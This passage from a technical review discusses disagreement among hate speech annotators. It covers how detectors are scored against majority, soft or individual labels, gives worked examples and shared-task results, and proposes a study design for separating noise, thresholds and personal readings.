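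Language models show that raters can rank comments alike and still mean different things by "hate speech". Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer the same ten questions. Scores based only on the models' answers ranked the comments much as the human scores did, with a correlation of 0.916. But the models were more likely to call comments "hate speech" than their general thresholds predicted, and generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models take the severe questions literally and apply "hate speech" broadly. People may differ in this way too, so a good fit on the overall scale could hide disagreement about whether a comment is hate speech, the one question that most datasets ask.

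### The missing study

Nobody appears to have collected the data needed to separate all these sources for hate speech and compare them with a linguistic task. The experiment on four tasks came closest, but it covered offence instead of hate, used a simplified anaphora task, and included only contested items.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* recommends that future projects have every annotator label every item, repeat the labelling and record information about the annotators. A study following that advice could recruit 120 people to label 200 posts for hate speech and identify what 200 pronouns refer to. It should sample the items at random from existing datasets, including uncontested ones, so that it can also measure how common lasting disagreement is. Annotators should see the whole thread or passage each item comes from.

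Both tasks should offer two labels, so for each pronoun the researchers could choose two possible antecedents beforehand, such as the engine and the boxcar in the railway dialogue. After each answer, annotators would say whether a reasonable person could choose the other label. Half the annotators, chosen at random, would receive detailed guidelines for both tasks, and the rest would receive only brief instructions.

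Every annotator would label all the items three times, at least two weeks apart. Two rounds can show that people changed their labels, but not whether they made random errors or changed their minds. With three rounds, lasting changes of mind would make the first and third rounds agree less than consecutive rounds do, while random errors would affect every pair of rounds equally.

Each person would give 1,200 labels, which at half a minute each would take ten hours, about a quarter of what VariErr required. Using four times as many items per task as the four-task experiment would roughly halve the margins of error for the gap between self-agreement and mutual agreement, so a difference of more than about 2.5 points between the tasks would probably be real. Having 60 people in each group instead of 16 would also roughly halve the uncertainty from the choice of annotators.

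The analysis would first use the repeated labels to set aside momentary noise, and then separate thresholds from personal readings. If two people differ only in their thresholds, the same person should be the one who applies the label in all their lasting disagreements. In *ArMIS*, a lower threshold could explain the roughly 167 tweets that the moderate woman called misogynistic and the liberal woman did not, but not the roughly 30 where their labels were reversed. Repeated labels would make it possible to tell whether those 30 were slips or tweets that the two women read differently.

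If personal readings caused a much larger share of the disagreement about posts than of the disagreement about pronouns, even among annotators with detailed guidelines, researchers would have good grounds for calling hate speech detection the more subjective task. If the two shares were similar, researchers would find it hard to justify calling only one of the tasks subjective. If thresholds explained most of the disagreement about posts, annotators would largely agree about which posts are worse and disagree about how bad a post must be to count as hate speech.

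Even if personal readings accounted for a large share of the disagreement, that would not show that the readings are defensible. The follow-up question would show whether annotators who keep disagreeing accept each other's answers as reasonable. If each side instead insists that the other is wrong, researchers cannot use the statistics to tell which side is right and would have to examine the annotators' reasons.

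## What should a hate speech detector be scored against?

Nobody has run that study yet, but developers still have to decide what counts as a correct answer when they test a hate speech detector. They usually choose the majority label. Basile and colleagues argued in 2021 that evaluation should take disagreement into account. Researchers now have several ways to do this, but different methods can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

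### One post and two systems

Suppose annotators 1, 2 and 3 call a post hateful, and annotators 4 and 5 do not. System A predicts one label for everybody, "hateful". System B predicts a separate label for each annotator, "hateful" for annotators 1 and 2 and "not hateful" for the other three.

| Scored against | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label ("hateful") | right | wrong |
| Soft label (60% hateful) | predicts 100%, distance 0.8 | predicts 40%, distance 0.4 |
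| Individual labels | 3 of 5 right | 4 of 5 right |

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares of both labels. For system A, this is |1.0 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4| = 0.8.

System A does better against the majority label, and system B does better on the other two measures. Which result matters depends on why annotators 4 and 5 disagreed with the rest. If they clicked the wrong button, "hateful" is the right answer, and system B has partly learnt to predict mistakes. If all five gave considered and defensible answers, system B describes them better. If the post makes no sense without the rest of the thread, a system that requested the thread would be more useful than either.

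A system can match the soft label closely and still mispredict how individual annotators responded. If it predicted that annotators 1, 4 and 5 would say "hateful", it would match the 60% exactly, for a distance of 0, but it would be wrong about four of the five people.

### Predicting individual annotators

The 2025 edition of the Learning With Disagreements shared task scored systems against both soft labels and individual labels. Its datasets cover irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and natural language inference, but not hate speech.

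For yes-or-no labels, Leonardelli and colleagues compared soft labels using the Manhattan distance, the measure in the table above, which runs from 0 to 2. Earlier editions had used cross-entropy, which has some counterintuitive properties. For example, a perfect prediction scores 0 if annotators are unanimous but 0.67 if they split 60 to 40, so a system's score depends partly on how divided the annotators were.

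The Manhattan distance is less suitable for rating scales because it treats all wrong ratings as equally wrong. If every annotator rates a remark 1 out of 6 for sarcasm, predicting that they all chose 2 gives a distance of 2, and so does predicting that they all chose 6. The organisers therefore used the Wasserstein distance for scales. It multiplies the share of ratings that would have to move by how far they would have to move, which gives 1 for the first prediction and 5 for the second. A scale from "harmless" to "calls for violence" would also need the Wasserstein distance.

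For individual labels, the organisers measured the share that a system got wrong. For rating scales, they used the average distance from the true rating, divided by the scale's range. The baseline in the table always predicts the most frequent label.

| Dataset | Annotators | Baseline error | Best system's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony (yes or no) | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Sarcasm (1 to 6) | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
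| Inference (three labels) | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |
| Paraphrase (−5 to 5) | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |

The irony task is probably the closest to hate speech detection, since hundreds of crowdworkers gave yes-or-no judgements of social media posts. The winning system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and no other system was significantly better than the baseline. Predicting the share of annotators who saw irony was somewhat easier. The best estimate was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline.

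Systems did much better on the inference and paraphrase datasets, where the same four people labelled every item and explained their labels. The leading systems used those explanations, and few hate speech datasets include anything similar. On all four datasets, the systems were trained on earlier labels from every test annotator, so the results do not measure how well they would predict the labels of new annotators.

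The winning team found that examples of an annotator's earlier labels greatly improved predictions, while demographic information made almost no difference. This fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that an annotator's ID number is more useful than their age or gender. However, another team reported gains from using nationality and ethnicity.

Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, tested a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, without training it on the datasets. It got 41.4% of the individual irony labels wrong, worse than the baseline, even though the team took the most common of several guesses for each annotator. The team also had a second model check each step of the reasoning, then picked the guess with the best steps. This works well in mathematics but hardly improved on a single guess here. A step such as "some readers will take this literally" can be sensible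 and still be wrong about a particular annotator, unlike a step in a proof, which is either valid or not. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

*Bridging the Gap* (2025) also found that language models were poor at reproducing individual labels, in this case crowdworkers' judgments of whether tweets from 2020 were offensive, collected by Leonardelli and colleagues. Its error analysis includes some real tweets, often ironic, that resemble the invented post above. The ordinary model gave these tweets the majority label, "not offensive", while a model designed to capture several perspectives gave them the minority label. Those answers are false alarms when scored against the majority label, but they brought the model closer to the actual distribution of labels.

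### Why scores fall on contested posts

Systems trained on majority labels do much worse on posts that divide annotators. Leonardelli and colleagues showed this in 2021 with BERT, an early language model, which they trained on tweets that at least four of five annotators agreed on. They also had five people relabel 1,173 test tweets from OffensEval 2020, an offensive-language detection competition, and rescored 81 of the 85 entries. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

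| Annotators' votes | BERT | OffensEval entries (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 86.0 | 91.5 |
| 4 to 1 | 76.8 | 81.7 |
| 3 to 2 | 57.4 | 65.6 |

Most entries in the OffensEval competition scored above 90. But the annotators were unanimous on 76% of the relabelled tweets and split three to two on only 10%, so the high scores mainly reflect performance on easy tweets.

Those figures are old, but later studies also show that models do worse on posts that annotators disagree about. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) found this with several models on Leonardelli and colleagues' tweets. On HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues reported in 2026 that accuracy fell from 80.1% on posts with unanimous labels to 57.9% on the others. They too used BERT, but newer models have the same problem. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which draws on 14 annotation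 studies, found that large language models agreed much less with human annotators, and less with each other, on texts that divided the humans.

Even an ideal detector would score lower on contested posts. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain post offensive. If five randomly chosen annotators split three to two over it, the majority will call it offensive only 60% of the time. A detector that always gave the view of most people would then match the gold label, the annotators' majority vote, on 60% of such posts. A better model could not raise that figure, but more annotators would make the gold label more reliable.

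The calculation is the same whether the annotators hold different values or are guessing, so the fall in scores is not evidence of subjectivity. *Observational Equivalence* attributes much of the disagreement between models and humans to ambiguity in the texts or instructions, but differences in values could produce the same pattern.

Leonardelli and colleagues showed that the majority labels on divisive tweets are not arbitrary. BERT scored 63.9 when they trained it only on tweets with three-to-two votes, and 50.5 when they replaced those labels with random ones. But the labels could reflect either a real majority opinion or just a common habit, such as marking every swearword.

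### Removing inconsistency before scoring

Gordon and colleagues corrected the labels before scoring, using their estimates of how often annotators depart from their primary label (the one they would give most often). Such departures make a vote look closer than it really is, much as random clicks would, so removing them enlarges the majority. For two labels:

adjusted share = (observed share − departure rate) / (1 − 2 × departure rate)

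If six of ten annotators call a comment toxic and the departure rate is 17.6%, the adjusted share is (0.600 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65%. Gordon and colleagues then randomly drew ten new labels for each comment from the adjusted shares and compared the system's prediction with each label.

An ideal classifier that always predicts the majority label has a ROC AUC of 1 by definition on an ordinary test set, but only 0.734 after the correction. ROC AUC is the probability that a system ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. A real classifier fell from 0.973 to 0.726. An ideal classifier for word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses, still had an accuracy of 99.7%. Accuracy is a different measure, and word sense disambiguation is an easy linguistic task, so this result is weak evidence about anaphora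 or inference.

The ideal classifier also found only 49.4% of the adjusted "toxic" labels. The other half belonged to annotators whom the majority had outvoted.

The limit of 0.734 dates from 2021, but better models cannot raise it because it depends only on the labels. It is probably too low, though. Gordon and colleagues checked their method on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times, which shows fairly directly which label each person gives most often. The correction closed only about a third of the gap between the score on ordinary individual labels and the score on these more reliable ones. A second method, which used patterns across annotators to estimate departures from their usual labels, put the limit at 0.806.

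### One output per annotator or per group

Majority labels can also make poor training data. Different annotators usually judge different posts, so two posts with the same insult can receive opposite majority labels even if every annotator is consistent. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, avoided this by training a model with a separate output for each annotator.

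One study used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. Its model processes each post with a shared BERT model and has 18 outputs, each trained on one annotator's labels. When the task requires a single answer, the model takes a majority vote of the outputs. This model scored an F1 of 59.5 against the majority labels, compared with 57.3 for an ordinary model trained on those labels, and took about two minutes longer to train. It scored 63.2 against individual annotators' labels.

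Disagreement between the outputs also tracked disagreement between the annotators better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. A platform could use disagreement between the outputs to decide which posts to send to human moderators. But the outputs sometimes disagree when the annotators don't. All the annotators who saw "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" called it hateful, but only 44% of the outputs did.

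Muhumuza and colleagues had less success with the same design on HateXplain. Accuracy on disputed posts fell from 57.9% to 54.5%, and training on soft labels did not help either (57.7%). They conclude that the problem is the annotation, not the choice of model. But they measured accuracy against the majority label, so a model could not score higher by representing the minority view. The amount of data per annotator may also matter. Gab annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, whereas the HateXplain model included an output for any annotator with at least 50 training posts.

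In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) deal with scarce labels by grouping annotators. They calculate kappa for every pair of annotators who labelled some of the same items, then use an algorithm to sort them into clusters, usually three, whose members tend to agree. The members of each cluster vote on its label for an item, and the model has one output per cluster.

Across 13 hate speech datasets, mostly in African languages, the best version averaged a macro-F1 of 73.9, compared with 61.2 for models trained on majority labels. Two of the majority-label models seem to have learnt very little. The English one scored 47.4, almost exactly what a program would get by labelling every post harmless, and the isiZulu one scored 21.0, about what a program would get by giving every post the same label. Without these two datasets, the difference shrinks from about 13 points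 to 6.

The clusters seem to contribute little to the improvement. In seven of the 13 datasets, the same three or four people labelled everything, so each annotator was their own cluster. On the other six, the model with one output per cluster averaged 72.1, and a similar model with one output per annotator averaged 71.5. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping labels separate during training, although clusters reduce the computation needed when there are many annotators. Despite the paper's title, Belay and colleagues also scored every model against the majority label.

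### What evaluations leave out

Khurana and colleagues list seven things that a system for subjective tasks should do, and checked how 64 papers had tested them.

| A system should | How the 64 papers tested this |
|---|---|
| recognise when a text calls for several perspectives | as a yes-or-no question or a matter of degree |
| tell ambiguity from polyphony | never explicitly |
| identify why people may disagree | directly in one paper, on inference |
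| predict people's labels accurately | the most common focus |
| reflect how common each opinion is | mostly with distance measures |
| represent every perspective, including minorities' | by comparing results across groups |
| present the perspectives without overloading the user | never |

Most papers tested only one or two of these. This is a rough picture, because the survey was not exhaustive and a single author classified each paper. Still, the neglected items include those that depend most on the diagnosis. A system that predicts 60% for the post in the first example gets a perfect distance of 0 even if it cannot distinguish an unclear post from a conflict of values.

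A simple test would show the system the rest of the thread. If the post was merely unclear, the prediction should move towards 0% or 100%. If people understood the post but disagreed about whether it was hateful, the prediction should stay roughly where it was. Researchers would need human labels with and without the thread to check that the system was right to change its prediction.

### Outvoted minorities and preserved mistakes

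Scoring against one gold label can hide the judgement of the people a post attacks. Suppose one annotator in ten belongs to the targeted group. If three randomly chosen annotators vote on each post, members of the group will cast at least two of the three votes less than 3% of the time. If only they recognise a certain coded insult, the gold label will nearly always be "not hateful", and a detector that misses the insult will be scored as correct. As Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues point out, general crowdsourcing platforms have few annotators with the relevant experience, so the others will usually outvote them.

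Soft labels record the group's judgement only as 10% of the label, without showing who gave it, so it could equally be annotator error. They can also penalise a detector for a correct answer. If everyone considers a post hateful but each annotator misclicks 10% of the time, the average soft label is 90% hateful. A detector that answers 100% has a distance of 0.2 from that label, while one that reproduces the misclicks has a distance of 0.

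Gordon and colleagues' correction would remove most of those misclicks, but not prejudice. If an annotator always excuses attacks on Muslims, that annotator's primary label for such attacks is "not hateful." Scoring annotator by annotator gives a system credit for predicting that label, which makes sense in a study of public opinion but not in a test of whether the system can protect Muslims from abuse.

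The same problem arises with preference data, in which people compare or rate a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two such datasets, which found that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples and that fewer than a quarter of those disagreements should count as pure error. Yet the major public datasets either have only one annotator per example or merge the annotators' labels into one.

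Xu and colleagues suggest measuring "minority regret", meaning how much worse a system serves a minority than a system designed for that group would. For hate speech, this could expose a detector that misses insults only their targets recognise. But people who excuse attacks on Muslims may be a minority of annotators too, and a system that disregards their labels would also have high regret. Deciding which minorities' regret should count therefore requires a judgement about which labels are defensible.

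The labels a hate speech detector should be scored against depend partly on whether it is meant to enforce a written policy or predict people's opinions. If it enforces a policy, people should have checked the labels against that policy, and results for contested posts should be reported separately. Soft labels or individual annotators' labels are better for a detector that predicts opinions, preferably with misclicks removed.

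A platform has to either remove a post or leave it up, even if it can predict everyone's opinion perfectly. Xu and colleagues point to courts, where a majority of judges issues a binding ruling and the others record their dissent. A moderation system could similarly remove a post but record that two of five annotators would have kept it, and why, so that a moderator hearing an appeal can consider their reasons.
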